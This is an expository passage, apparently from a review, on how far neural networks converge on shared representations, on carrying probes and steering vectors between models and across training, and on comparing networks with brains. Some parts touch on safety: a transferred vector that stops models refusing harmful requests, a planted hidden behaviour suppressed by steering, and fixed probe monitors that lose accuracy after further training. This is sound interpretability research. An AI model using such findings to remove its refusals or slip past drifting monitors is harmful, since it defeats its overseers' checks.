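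The trend may also have levelled off. Koepke and colleagues repeated the original test with 55 language models, including recent ones. When they ranked models by tests of reasoning and knowledge, the line fitted to the 2024 models predicted the recent models' agreement with vision models less accurately than the recent models' own average would have. The old trend partly continued when they used two measures closer to text prediction. All these comparisons used DINOv2 vision models, which may limit how high the agreement can go.

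The scores may be low because captions leave out most of what is in a picture. Huh and colleagues had found that longer captions raised the overlap. Koepke and colleagues tested captions of up to 500 words and found that the gains stopped at 100 to 250 words. At that point, CKA between vision and language models was 83–92% of its level between pairs of vision models. A stricter score, which correlates the models' rankings of all distances, reached only 51–58%. Three directions of variation carried 80% of CKA's weight, so two models can have a high CKA even if they match on little more than a few large divisions.

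### Which inputs are related, and how far apart they are

Neighbour overlap and CKA differ in two ways at once. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA covers the whole arrangement and depends on them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separates these differences with a measure that covers the whole arrangement but ignores distances.

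Their measure uses the *minimum spanning tree*, which is the set of links that connects all the inputs with the least total length. With n inputs, the tree has n − 1 links, and the score is the share of links that the two networks' trees have in common. In the six-input example, both trees connect duck, swan, heron, ferry, bus and tram in that order, so the score is 5/5. The link between heron and ferry has length 2 in one network and 6 in the other, but this difference does not affect the score.

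On the same 204 pairs of models, after null calibration, tree overlap rose with model size much as neighbour overlap did. You et al. then gave a shared link less weight the more the two networks disagreed about its length. The weight is exp(−|log(a / b)| / τ), where a and b are the link's lengths in the two networks after both are put on a common scale. A smaller τ reduces the weight more for the same disagreement.

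| τ | Weight of a link whose lengths differ by 10% | Share of neighbour overlap kept | Share of tree overlap kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

A stricter rule is bound to lower the scores, but the scores also grew less with model size as the rule became stricter, which is more informative. You et al. conclude that models converge on which inputs are related, both locally and across the whole arrangement, but much less on the distances between them.

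The claim about the whole arrangement is weaker. Every minimum spanning tree contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. *From Plato to Aristotle* finds that these links make up about 88% of the links shared by the vision and language models' trees, so tree overlap mostly measures the same thing as neighbour overlap with k = 1. The other shared links were more common than chance would predict, but showed no established trend with model size.

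### Comparing language models with one another

Agreement is much higher within one modality. *The Wittgensteinian Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports an average CKA of 0.904 and a neighbour overlap of 0.562 across 406 pairs of language models. The average CKA was 0.857 for vision models and 0.440 for models of three-dimensional shapes.

Shared training text can't fully explain the similarity between networks. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compares five models of about a billion parameters (adjustable connection strengths), each trained on a single language. On translations of the same sentences, their average similarity score (CKA) was 0.71, against 0.18 when the researchers shuffled which sentences were paired. Among smaller models, similarity rose steadily as the training text grew from 5 to 1,000 megabytes.

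*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) gives the most direct evidence for the trend with size. It compares 23 language models from five families, with 160 million to 32 billion parameters. For each of 1,456 words, the study found the direction in a model's representations that most increases its tendency to produce that word. It compared the arrangement of these directions between models from different families, using a form of CKA that corrects for chance. Agreement was 0.78 in the late layers, compared with 0.002 when the words were shuffled. Within a family, agreement rose by about 0.05 for every tenfold increase in size, but most of the rise came below a billion parameters, and agreement levelled off in larger models.

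The dispute about vision and language does not affect this result. In *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) also argue that the larger comparison sets weaken the case for convergence across modalities but do not affect the growth of agreement within one modality.

Models can agree strongly overall but still disagree about similar inputs. In *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, Wu and Khosla (2026) compared 16 models, from older ones such as GPT-2 to recent Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. They ranked all pairs of sentences by distance in each model and correlated the rankings. Over all pairs of sentences from the web, the correlation was about 0.53. It fell to about 0.31 when they counted only pairs in which one sentence was among the other's nearest 20%, and to about 0.10 for the nearest 0.5%.

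Some of this drop may be statistical, because close pairs cover a narrow range of distances and a little noise can reorder them. But the method doesn't always produce a drop. In a simulation where two models shared fine structure but differed in their broad layout, the local score was higher. Some other evidence conflicts with the drop. Koepke and colleagues found correlations of 0.94 to 0.98 when six language models ordered captions of the same category of object, though their test used fewer models and covered all pairs within a category, not only the closest. How much fine structure language models share seems to depend heavily on the models and the texts.

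Wu and Khosla also tested what the shared structure depends on by giving one model the original sentences and the other altered versions. If agreement stays high, the shared structure does not depend on what was altered.

- Changing the logic of a sentence, as from "Nobody is riding the bicycle" to "A person is riding the bicycle", cut the correlation from 0.43 to 0.18. This was the largest drop among the four changes of meaning they tested.
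- Swapping roles, as from "The president advised the doctor" to "The doctor advised the president", barely changed it. Neither did changes to sentence order or to the structure of clauses.
- In a separate set of sentences, paraphrasing lowered it only from 0.47 to 0.44, while scrambling the words lowered it to 0.22.

The shared structure therefore reflects more than vocabulary, but it captures some differences in meaning much better than others. A limit such as "the system may not change the operator's settings" depends on who does what to whom, and high similarity gives little assurance about that kind of distinction. The correlation was still 0.31 when both models received lists of invented words, so some of the agreement does not involve meaning.

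### Untrained networks

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared 14 language models on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. The average CKA was 0.612 between trained models and 0.864 between untrained versions with random connection strengths. Neighbour overlap at k = 5 was also higher for the untrained models, at 0.592 against 0.435. These results seem to undermine the idea that networks come to represent the world alike as they learn.

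These are raw scores, and the CKA figures are open to Gröger's objection because the models' representations contain more numbers than there were problems. But chance can't explain the neighbour overlap, since two unrelated networks would share only 5 / 799 of their neighbours, or about 0.006. Usama and Chang attribute the similarity to the models' shared design. The inputs probably matter too. An untrained network still mixes the words it receives, so problems with similar wording or format can end up close together in any such network.

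Null calibration would not remove this kind of similarity. Shuffling estimates the score two networks would get if their representations were unrelated, but untrained networks' representations are related through their inputs and design. To find out what training adds, researchers also need an untrained baseline, like the one McGrath and colleagues used for their chess probes. Few convergence studies report one.

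Usama and Chang compare trained networks with untrained ones, so their result does not show whether larger trained networks are more or less alike than smaller trained ones. Training could first push networks apart, as each develops its own features, and more training or greater size could then bring them closer together.

Usama and Chang also found that models were more alike overall on the problems that fewer of them solved. CKA was 0.897 on problems that at most 4 of the 14 models solved and 0.830 on those that at least 10 solved. If models became alike by representing problems correctly, they should instead be most alike on the problems they solve. Mathematics did fit that pattern, with a CKA of 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that there are few correct ways to do arithmetic, so models that succeed have to work alike.

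Usama and Chang also split each model at the layer where a probe could first predict whether its answer would be correct. CKA was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. The second figure is far below the 0.78 that Murphy and Brostow found in late layers, but they compared how models arrange single words, while Usama and Chang compared the state of each model at the end of a whole problem. Models may share many concepts and still combine them differently when they work out an answer. The later stage matters more for a learned limit, because that is where the system determines what it will do.

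### Level of agreement and trend with scale

Most of the apparent contradictions disappear once we distinguish how much networks agree from whether their agreement is increasing. Overlap can triple from 0.05 to 0.15 and still be low, or stay at a high 0.6 without any convergence. Wu and Khosla found stronger agreement overall than in small neighbourhoods, but they note that this does not mean overall agreement grows faster with capability. It also matters whether the networks received the same kind of data.

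| Networks compared | Level | Trend with size or capability |
|---|---|---|
| Vision and language, nearest 1% of inputs | Overlap of about 0.14 | Rises, also after calibration; seems to level off for recent models |
| Vision and language, ten nearest of a million inputs | Overlap near zero | No clear rise |
| Vision and language, whole arrangement | Depends on the correction | Disputed |
| Language models, directions for single words | CKA of 0.78 | Rises up to about a billion parameters, then flat |
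| Language models, nearest 0.5% of sentences | Rank correlation of about 0.10 | Not tested |
| Language models on 800 problems | CKA of 0.612 trained, 0.864 untrained | Not tested |

The evidence therefore best supports a modest form of convergence. Networks of different kinds increasingly agree on broad categories. Language models agree with one another considerably more, though their agreement may have stopped rising at sizes that are small by current standards. Part of the remaining dispute is about definitions. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that nobody can judge whether networks converge without specifying which differences between them count. Almost any two networks can match on a small enough set of inputs if any linear transformation is allowed, but almost none will match if the distances between representations have to be identical.

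### Agreement between networks and agreement with people

All these scores compare networks with other networks, so they cannot show that the shared concepts are human ones. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds a related philosophical objection, that similarity between two networks does not settle what their representations are about. Two networks could group photographs of cows together because of the cows or because of the grass. If nearly every cow stands on grass, each photograph has the same neighbours either way.

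Researchers can also measure only networks whose internals they can access. Here, those were openly available models, some of them several years old. None was chosen because it outperforms people.

The more serious gap for limits on goals is that a similarity score can miss differences at the edges of concepts, because it averages over many inputs and most of them are ordinary. In the lake example, suppose an engineer compares the old water system with its replacement on 1,000 days when only the lake pump ran and one day when the well ran too. If the two systems share every neighbour on the pump days and none on the well day, the overlap is 1,000 / 1,001, or about 0.999. The score is almost perfect even though the systems differ on the one day that determines whether the cap protects the lake.

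## Reusing probes and steering vectors on other models and on later versions

Researchers can test whether two networks share a particular concept by taking the direction for that concept from one network and using it in the other. This test is more direct than a similarity score, which can be high without showing that the networks share any particular concept. If a small model's probe for harmful requests also detects them in a larger model, the two models represent at least that concept in corresponding ways.

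### Carrying a direction from one model to another

Since the individual numbers in two networks' representations don't correspond, researchers translate between them with an *affine map*, which multiplies a representation by a matrix (a table of numbers) and adds a fixed offset. The experiment has five steps:

1. Run both models on the same ordinary text, such as encyclopedia sentences, and record the representations at one layer of each.
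2. Fit one map that predicts model B's representations from model A's, and another for the reverse direction.
3. Find the concept's direction in model A from labelled examples.
4. Carry the direction into model B.
5. Test it there, and compare it with a direction found in model B itself.

The maps are fitted without the concept's labels, so a transferred direction can work only if the correspondence between the models on ordinary text also holds for the concept.

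Probes and steering vectors need different rules in step 4. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, derive both rules from the two maps, which one can write as

h_B ≈ M h_A + b and h_A ≈ N h_B + c.

Here h_A and h_B are the two models' representations of the same input. A steering vector δ is a change to a representation. Adding it in model A changes the predicted representation in model B by

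M(h_A + δ) + b − (M h_A + b) = Mδ.

The offset cancels, and the steering vector travels forward through the map.

A probe w does a different job, because it turns a representation into a score, w · h_A. To get the same score from model B, one has to express h_A in terms of h_B, and that takes the reverse map:

w · h_A ≈ w · (N h_B + c) = (Nᵀw) · h_B + constant.

The probe for model B is therefore Nᵀw, where Nᵀ (the transpose of N) is N with its rows and columns swapped. The constant shifts every score equally, so it doesn't affect which inputs score highest.

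Changing units works the same way. Converting from metres to centimetres multiplies a length by 100 but divides a price per metre by 100. A steering vector changes like the length, and a probe changes like the price.

In an invented example, model B stores model A's first number at twice its size and the second at half its size. The direction (0.6, 0.8) in model A becomes (1.2, 0.4) in model B when it is carried over as a steering vector, and (0.3, 1.6) when it is carried over as a probe.

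| Input | In model A | Score in A | In model B | Score in B, probe rule | Score in B, steering rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (3, 0) | 1.8 | (6, 0) | 1.8 | 7.2 |
| Second | (0, 3) | 2.4 | (0, 1.5) | 2.4 | 0.6 |

The probe rule reproduces the scores exactly, while the steering rule reverses the ranking. The two rules agree only in special cases, such as when the map is a pure rotation.

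### Between sizes of the same family

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fitted maps between two sizes each of Pythia (70 and 160 million parameters), GPT-2 (small and medium) and Gemma 2 (2 and 9 billion parameters). They trained the two maps for each pair of models together, so that each map roughly undoes the other.

The first test of the maps was *model stitching*, which passes the output of one model's early layers through the map and into the later layers of the other model. Stitching the 2-billion-parameter Gemma into the 9-billion one raised the larger model's prediction error by 39%. For GPT-2 the rise was 11%.

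Mapping the smaller Gemma's representations into the larger model's space and back raised the smaller model's error by less than 1%, but the reverse round trip raised the larger model's error by 13%. The larger model's representations evidently contain information that is lost when they are mapped into the smaller model's space. A direction transferred from the smaller model therefore cannot capture distinctions present only in the larger one.

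The researchers fitted probes on the full representations of the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, then used the map to apply them to the larger Pythia model. Across eight yes-or-no classification tasks, these probes were about as accurate as probes fitted directly on the larger model. Probes that used only a few features did worse, especially on tasks about programming code and language, until the researchers refitted them.

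Steering gave a more mixed picture. For each of 20 European languages, the researchers computed a vector from English text towards text in that language. They then steered the model on 163 prompts that did not request any language, and counted the responses in the intended one. Some of the results for the larger Gemma were:

| Language | Steered with its own vector | Steered with the smaller model's vector |
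|---|---|---|
| German | 85% | 83% |
| Spanish | 80% | 69% |
| Swedish | 79% | 31% |
| Greek | 87% | 4% |
| Czech | 55% | 0% |
| French | 9% | 69% |

The smaller model's Greek vector produced Greek 85% of the time in that model, so both models had a Greek direction that worked, but the map did not convert one into the other. The map was fitted on web text, and transfer was better for languages that are common there. A failed transfer may therefore mean that the map was fitted on too few relevant examples, not that the target lacks the concept. The French result shows that the target's own vector is not always a good benchmark.

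Chen and colleagues also compared different kinds of features in GPT-2. Structural features, such as one that responds to the last comma in a list, carried over fairly consistently. Features tied to meaning, such as food or animals, tended to carry over either well or badly. The researchers suggest that larger models use much of their extra capacity for increasingly specific meanings. Limits on goals mostly involve such meanings, so an average over all features would be a poor guide to how well the concepts in a limit carry over.

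Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, state the general idea behind such experiments. If two models share their training data and split text into the same *tokens* (words or pieces of words), an affine map should link some layer of one to some layer of the other. They tested this on the same two sizes of Gemma, fitting the maps on ten million tokens.

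One test used a vector, computed from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, that stops a model from refusing harmful requests. GPT-4.1 judged the steered responses. The vector carried over from another model had much the same effect as the target model's own, though each plotted point averages only 15 responses. In multiple-choice tests of other behaviours, the two kinds of vector also changed the larger model's answers in similar ways on most tasks.

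Fitting a map doesn't require running the models on text. Each language model stores an output vector for every token it can produce, and chooses the next token by comparing its final representation with these vectors. Models of the same family usually share a vocabulary, so their output vectors can be paired token by token. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (Lee, Weber and colleagues, 2025) fitted a linear map on 100,000 such pairs and used it to transfer steering vectors from Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters to one with 8 billion.

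They tested seven behaviours, including refusal, flattery and *corrigibility* (willingness to let people change the model's goals). In most cases the transferred vector had a similar effect to the model's own across a range of strengths. They suggest the method works because each layer adds its output to a running total, so a vector added in the middle of the network can still affect the final comparison with the output vectors.

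This result is weaker evidence about concepts than it may seem. The map captures only which words a direction makes more likely. For example, a vector for preferring immediate rewards, carried from the 8-billion-parameter model to the 3-billion one, lay close to the words "straightforward", "simpler" and "immediate". Lee and colleagues also measured corrigibility by which of two written answers the model favoured. Making a model favour the answer "yes, change my goals" doesn't show that it would apply the concept correctly when someone tried to change its goals.

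### Between different families

Sadeghi and Becker transferred directions between three models from different developers: Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), Qwen 3.5 (9 billion) and Gemma 3 (12 billion). They fitted the maps between models on 12,800 pieces of Wikipedia text and tested two concepts, the truthfulness of an answer and the sentiment of a review.

Within a single model, the best probe was not the best steering vector in any of the six combinations of model and concept tested. The comparison held side effects equal, measured by how much each steering vector disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text. For truthfulness, steering with the best probe direction had only 21–64% of the effect of steering with the *mean difference*, the vector from the average representation of false answers to that of true ones.

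Probing and steering can need different directions. Answers vary in ways unrelated to truth, which adds noise to a probe's score, so a good probe gives less weight to directions in which the examples vary a lot for other reasons. Steering needs the direction that moves the model from one kind of case to the other. In Gemma, the mean difference for truthfulness hardly worked as a probe but still steered the model.

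A probe's score is the probability that it ranks a random example with the concept above a random one without it. Guessing scores 0.5, and the models' own best probes scored 0.96–0.98. A probe carried over to a target model kept 81–91% of the advantage over guessing that the target's own probe had. If the target's own probe scores 0.96, a carried-over probe that keeps 85% of the advantage scores 0.5 + 0.85 × 0.46 = 0.89.

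Steering vectors kept 44–93% of the native effect. In 11 of 12 comparisons, this was a smaller share than the probes kept. In the four transfers into Gemma, probes kept 86–91% of the native advantage when transferred with the probe rule, but only −10% to 17% when transferred with the steering rule.

Probes seem to carry over better than steering vectors, but the evidence is modest. The probe scores were close to their maximum, which makes the differences between them look smaller. On a scale without that ceiling, probes kept 65–79% of the native separation and beat steering in 9 of the 12 comparisons. By the criteria fixed in advance, nine comparisons were inconclusive. The maps also explained only 13–47% of the variation in the concept texts, compared with 48–70% for ordinary text, so some of the loss in steering may come from the maps.

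The third concept tested was "unknown", meaning questions that a model fails to answer correctly in six attempts. Probes carried over from another model kept 89–96% of the native advantage, yet the models agreed only moderately on which questions were unknown, as expected, since each model has its own gaps in knowledge. A probe's direction can therefore transfer well between two models even when the concept applies to different questions in each.

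A transferred vector can also work without pointing in the same direction as the target model's own vector. Sentiment vectors carried into Gemma from the other two models were almost perpendicular to Gemma's own vector or pointed slightly away from it, but they still had about 70% of its effect.

### Cases that the map has never seen

In the lake example, suppose the engineers want to carry the old system's probe for "from the lake" into the upgraded one. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the old system represent each day by one number, the litres p through the lake pump. The upgraded one represents it by two, p and the litres w from the well. The engineers fit the reverse map on ordinary days:

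old representation ≈ α p + β w.

The well never ran on those days, so w is always zero and any value of β fits equally well. Sadeghi and Becker fitted their maps with ridge regression, which penalizes large coefficients, so here it would give β = 0 and α close to 1. The carried probe would read 1,000 litres on the later day, when the lake actually loses 2,800 litres.

This transplant would look like a complete success on every pump day. The result would be the same whether the upgraded system's own cap depends on pump water or on the lake's losses, because the engineers' choice of days already determined what the probe measures. A successful transfer shows that a linear correspondence holds on text or situations like those used to fit and test it, but not that the two systems would classify a new case the same way. Bello and colleagues accordingly limit their hypothesis to inputs from the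 same range as the training data.

The gaps in capability are narrow too. The Pythia models differ in size by a factor of 2.3, the two Gemma 2 models by 4.5 and the most unequal Llama pair by 8. Sadeghi and Becker's models are all of similar size, and the largest has 12 billion parameters. Bello and colleagues leave open whether a model with 100 million parameters could steer one with 70 billion.

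Some policy proposals depend on methods transferring between models that differ much more in size. *Position* (Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues, 2025) proposes requiring AI companies to release small "analog" versions of their most advanced models, with 0.5–5% of the parameters (20 to 200 times fewer), so that outsiders can develop safety methods on them. The paper argues that safety methods transfer reliably across model sizes, but the steering-vector experiments it describes involve much smaller differences in size.

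In one of these experiments, Oozeer and colleagues planted a hidden behaviour in a model with half a billion parameters and found a vector that suppressed it. When they transferred the vector to models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, it cut the rate of the behaviour from nearly 100% to under 5%. However, they used a more flexible, nonlinear map for the transfer. According to Bello and colleagues, the same work had mixed or negative results with affine maps, and it fitted its maps to the same data as the steering vectors. Such a map may have learned the concept during fitting, so its success is weaker evidence that the two models already shared the concept.

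### Old probes on later versions

When a network keeps learning, as the lake system did, its later version starts from the earlier version's connections, so researchers can apply an old probe to the later version without a map.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) tested probes for harmful requests on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Each base model had two successors, the developer's chat version and a reasoning model made by *distillation*, which here meant training on 800,000 examples produced with a stronger model. The main test set pairs safe and unsafe prompts that contain the same alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?"

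In the successors, the direction from safe to unsafe prompts had rotated by 17° to 35°. Yet the old probe's score, on the same 0.5-to-1 scale as above, changed by −0.011 to +0.027. On a second set of prompts, which the probe was not trained on, it changed by −0.015 to +0.053.

A rotation of 30° leaves cos 30°, or about 87%, of the separation between the two groups if nothing else changes. The distilled models kept 88–98%, more than expected from their rotations. The movement of the concept's direction was also not unusual compared with that of 38 control directions for unrelated labels, so distillation seems to have shifted the representations in general rather than this concept in particular.

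A probe that can be reused on another model does not necessarily detect harm. On the second test set, the probes flagged 29–42% of the benign prompts that sound harmful, and Tsatsos concludes that they partly detect the appearance of harm. Successfully reusing such a probe preserves its mistakes along with its accuracy.

How well a probe transfers also depends on the position it reads. *Represented but misread* (2026) tests probes for a text's authorship in base models and their further trained versions, across six model families. Probes that read positions within the text transferred between versions with little loss. Probes that read the position where the model forms its answer transferred only partly, and for one model and type of text hardly at all. The paper concludes that further training left most of the information in place but changed how the models used it. A learned limit on an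 AI's goals could fail in the same way if the model still represented the relevant concept but no longer used it as before when making decisions.

### Fixed and refitted probes

Comparing an old probe with a newly fitted one shows whether a concept has become harder to read or has only moved. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) makes this comparison on a memory task. Each prompt pairs words with other words, adds distracting text and then asks about one of the pairs. A probe predicts the right answer from the model's representation.

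As a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model went through *reinforcement learning* (training that rewards successful results), the accuracy of a fixed probe fell from 86.4% to 71.4%. The accuracy of a probe refitted at each step fell only to 79.2%. Refitting therefore prevented about 8 points of the fixed probe's 15-point loss, but not the other 7.

An engineer who refits the probe after every update would see a smaller loss in performance than a monitor using the original probe would have. Refitting an affine map for each new version can also hide changes, because the map absorbs any linear change between versions. The concept then appears stable even if its direction has turned completely. Such results show that someone with access to both versions could find the concept again, but not that a fixed monitor would keep working.

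Training can, in a sense, refit a learned limit, because it can adjust a concept and the part of the system that uses it together. But it puts pressure on the two to stay matched only if the training tasks involve the limit. In the lake example, that pressure would be weak if the system never came near its cap during a further round of training.

How much representations drift depends on the training. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos found that reinforcement learning had barely changed the representations of the models available for his study, so he could not use them to test whether a probe still works after representations change. The probe's design also matters. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) uses probes to predict whether a model will succeed at a task, not to detect a human concept. A probe of one design, trained at step 200,000 of a model's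 training, still scored about 0.75 on the final version, where guessing gives 0.5. A probe of another design fell from 0.67 to 0.56 on later versions.

### Following many features through training

A probe tracks one concept that a researcher chose. To see what happens to a network's other concepts, researchers break its representations down into *features*, using a learned dictionary of thousands of directions, only a few of which are active at a time. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) explains that fitting a separate dictionary to each version of a network makes matching their features error-prone, because dictionaries with different random starting points learn partly different features even from the same data.

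A *crosscoder* avoids this by fitting one dictionary to several versions at once. Each feature keeps the same number in the list throughout, but has a separate direction for each version. If the direction turns, the feature has rotated. If its length shrinks towards zero, the feature has faded, and if it grows from zero, the feature has emerged. In an invented example with two-number representations:

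| Feature | Early direction | Late direction | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last comma in a list | (3, 4) | (4, 3) | Persisted, rotated by 16° |
| One particular word | (2, 0) | (0.1, 0) | Faded |
| Nouns formed from verbs | (0, 0.1) | (0, 3) | Emerged |

If a broad feature split, it would show up as one feature fading while two or more narrower ones emerge. The measured share of features that persist depends on how much a feature can rotate or shrink and still count as the same feature.

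*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) uses crosscoders to compare Pythia models at different stages of pretraining, including after 1 billion and 286 billion tokens. Among the features that mattered most and least for the grammar tasks, those that responded to low-level patterns or had no clear meaning tended to fade, while detectors for grammatical categories emerged and grew stronger. Features also developed from detectors of single tokens into detectors of whole groups, such as nouns formed from verbs.

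This development continued after accuracy on the tasks had levelled off, so tests of behaviour alone would not have revealed it. It also changed what the detector responds to, from one word to a class of words. This was an improvement, but nobody specified which broader class the early detector should come to respond to.

Later stages of training usually change less. Tsatsos describes work by Kissane and colleagues that applied a base model's dictionary to its chat version. For the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the base dictionary preserved 98.85% of the chat model's performance at predicting text, compared with 99.01% for a dictionary fitted to the chat model. But for an early 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, the base dictionary reconstructed the chat version's representations poorly.

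Individual features can also change even when the overall figure is high. In another study that Tsatsos describes, Galichin and colleagues found that old dictionaries reconstructed chat models' representations only 7–8% worse. The old features were still relevant, but they were active in different patterns. If a feature keeps its direction but responds to different inputs, a limit defined using that feature could apply to different cases.

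Safety training may change the parts of a model it targets more than the rest. Tsatsos cites evidence from Nguyen and colleagues that the way a model computes refusals depends on the method of further training, and that some methods create a distinct refusal mechanism. So even if features are stable on average, the few that a safety limit depends on may not be.

### Changes within a single run

Representations can also shift while a model works on one problem, without any training. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues, 2026) studied QwQ-32B, a model that writes out long chains of reasoning, on puzzles about stacking blocks. The disguised version keeps the same rules but replaces the names of the actions with unrelated words, so "attack" might mean "pick up". The model solved 96% of the ordinary puzzles and about a third of those in the main disguised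 set.

The researchers used 300 puzzles and 15 sets of replacement names. They left out one set because the model recognised the original puzzle behind it. They recorded the model's representations of the action words every 200 tokens. At first, the representations of different sets' words for the same action had little in common, but they grew more alike as the model reasoned, levelling off after about 7,000 tokens. For example, "attack", which meant "pick up" in one set, ended up close to another set's word for "pick up". The representations of words for different actions moved apart.

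To test whether this helped, the researchers took the later representations from successful runs and inserted them early in new ones. Accuracy rose by up to 10 percentage points for some sets of names, though the average gain was smaller. Representations averaged over all the sets worked best. In early layers, even random changes helped, perhaps because they weakened the words' usual meanings. In later layers, the refined representations clearly did better than random ones, which suggests the model was using the new meanings.

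The model that QwQ was built from showed almost the same shift when given QwQ's reasoning, so the effect doesn't depend on training for reasoning. Kharlapenko and colleagues studied only one reasoning model and one type of puzzle. The shift was appropriate in that case because the puzzle had redefined the words. Even so, a probe fitted to "attack" at the start of a run would not be reliable at the end. Similarly, a water system that receives its cap as a written instruction at the start of a long task could come to represent "from the lake" differently by the time it decides whether to switch on the well.

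## Comparing networks with people and brains as they improve

Researchers test how human-like a network's concepts are by comparing the network with people, using brain recordings or people's judgements about pictures and words. As networks improve, they become more like people on some of these measures, but on others the similarity levels off or declines.

### How researchers measure likeness to people

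The most common method tests how well a network predicts brain activity. Researchers show the same images to the network and to a person or an animal, then fit a linear map from the network's representations to the recorded activity. The map is like a set of probes, one for each recording site, but each probe predicts how strongly its site responds rather than whether a concept applies. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, use recordings from 168 electrodes in the *inferotemporal (IT) cortex*, which primates rely on to recognise objects. They fit the map on 90% of 2,560 images and correlate its predictions with the recorded responses to the other 10%.

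A second method uses similarity judgements, in which people see three pictures and choose the odd one out. *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (2023) describes 4.7 million such choices from 12,340 people about 1,854 photographs of objects. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) uses the same task to test networks. The two pictures with the most similar representations form a pair, and the third is taken as the network's choice.

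The six invented photographs from the earlier comparison of networks show how this works. The image network placed the swan at 1, the ferry at 5 and the bus at 10. The swan and the ferry are 4 apart and the ferry and the bus are 5 apart, so the bus is the odd one out. The language model placed them at 1, 8 and 9, which makes the swan the odd one out. If most people also choose the swan, the language model's answer counts as correct and the image network's as wrong. Random guessing would be correct a third of the time. The real test mostly measures agreement about broad categories, because three photographs drawn at random seldom differ only in detail.

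The remaining method compares which parts of an image matter to people and to a network. In an online game called ClickMe, people highlight the regions of a photograph that help identify the object. For the network, researchers calculate how much its decision would change if each pixel changed slightly. Each procedure produces an *importance map*, and the score is the correlation between the two maps. If people mark a cow's head and legs while the network's map highlights the grass, the score is low even when the network correctly labels the image "cow".

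### A peak and a decline in image recognition

For about a decade, networks that recognised objects more accurately also better predicted activity in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex. In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) report that this relationship has reversed. They measured accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories.

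They first looked at Brain-Score, a public leaderboard of networks tested on brain and behavioural data. The fit to IT neurons rose with ImageNet accuracy up to about 70%, where the best networks explained roughly half of the variation in the neurons' responses. The fit fell among more accurate networks.

The researchers then tested hundreds of networks from a public library covering ten years of computer vision. They used recordings from monkeys looking at different parts of natural images, and a version of ImageNet that allows for several objects in one photograph. Five people had spent much of a year labelling most of the same test images, which gave a human score for comparison. About 30% of the networks (111) performed within the human range, and four exceeded it. The networks' fit to IT activity again rose and then fell. EVA-02, one of the four superhuman networks, dates from 2023 but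 predicted IT activity only about as well as a network from 2019.

Importance maps showed the same pattern. The best match, from a network trained to withstand small, deliberately misleading changes to images, explained about 50% of the variance in the human maps. The match dropped steeply in more accurate networks, which relied more on background textures, overall image statistics and even watermarks.

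The study doesn't show that size makes networks less human-like. Below the turning point, brain fit correlated with accuracy and the amount of training data. Above it, no design choice the researchers examined explained the differences in fit, including the number of parameters, the number of layers and the diversity of the training data. The trend lines also follow the best-fitting networks at each level of accuracy, not typical ones.

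### Training towards human importance maps

The decline is reversible. *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (2022) introduces a training method that penalises a network both for wrong answers and for importance maps that differ from people's, so a network that labels a cow correctly because of the grass is still penalised.

*Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (Linsley, 2023) found that networks trained in this way avoided the trade-off between ImageNet accuracy and fit to IT. The added penalty used human maps and no brain recordings, so this is stronger evidence than a better match to the maps alone. *Sparks of Explainability Recent Advancements in Explaining Large Vision Models* (Fel, 2024) reports that the method also made networks more accurate. Networks can evidently use more human-like strategies without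 losing ability, but ordinary training does not reliably find those strategies.

The method's drawback is that people have to annotate the images. It can discourage a network from relying on grass in photographs of cows because people have marked where the cow is. This does not show whether the correction carries over to kinds of images that nobody has annotated, a question similar to the one about the well in the lake example.

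### Larger vision models that fit brains better

Linsley and colleagues compared networks that differed in many ways at once. To separate the effects of such differences, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues trained eight versions of DINOv3, a vision model that learns from unlabeled images, from scratch (*Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, 2025). They compared these with brain scans of eight people who each saw 10,000 natural scenes, and with faster magnetic recordings of four people who saw 22,500 images.

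Larger versions predicted the scans better:

| Version | Parameters | Average correlation with brain activity |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 21 million | 0.096 |
| Base | 86 million | 0.101 |
| Large | 300 million | 0.105 |
| Giant | 1.1 billion | 0.107 |

The trend is consistent but slight. Giant has about 50 times as many parameters as Small, but its score is only 0.011 higher. Larger versions also have longer representations, which can help a linear map fit better regardless of what the network has learned, and these scores do not correct for that. Training made more difference than size. In the largest DINOv3 model, which has 7 billion parameters, training raised the average from 0.03 to 0.09. These averages include many brain areas that respond weakly to images, and the best single location reached 0.45.

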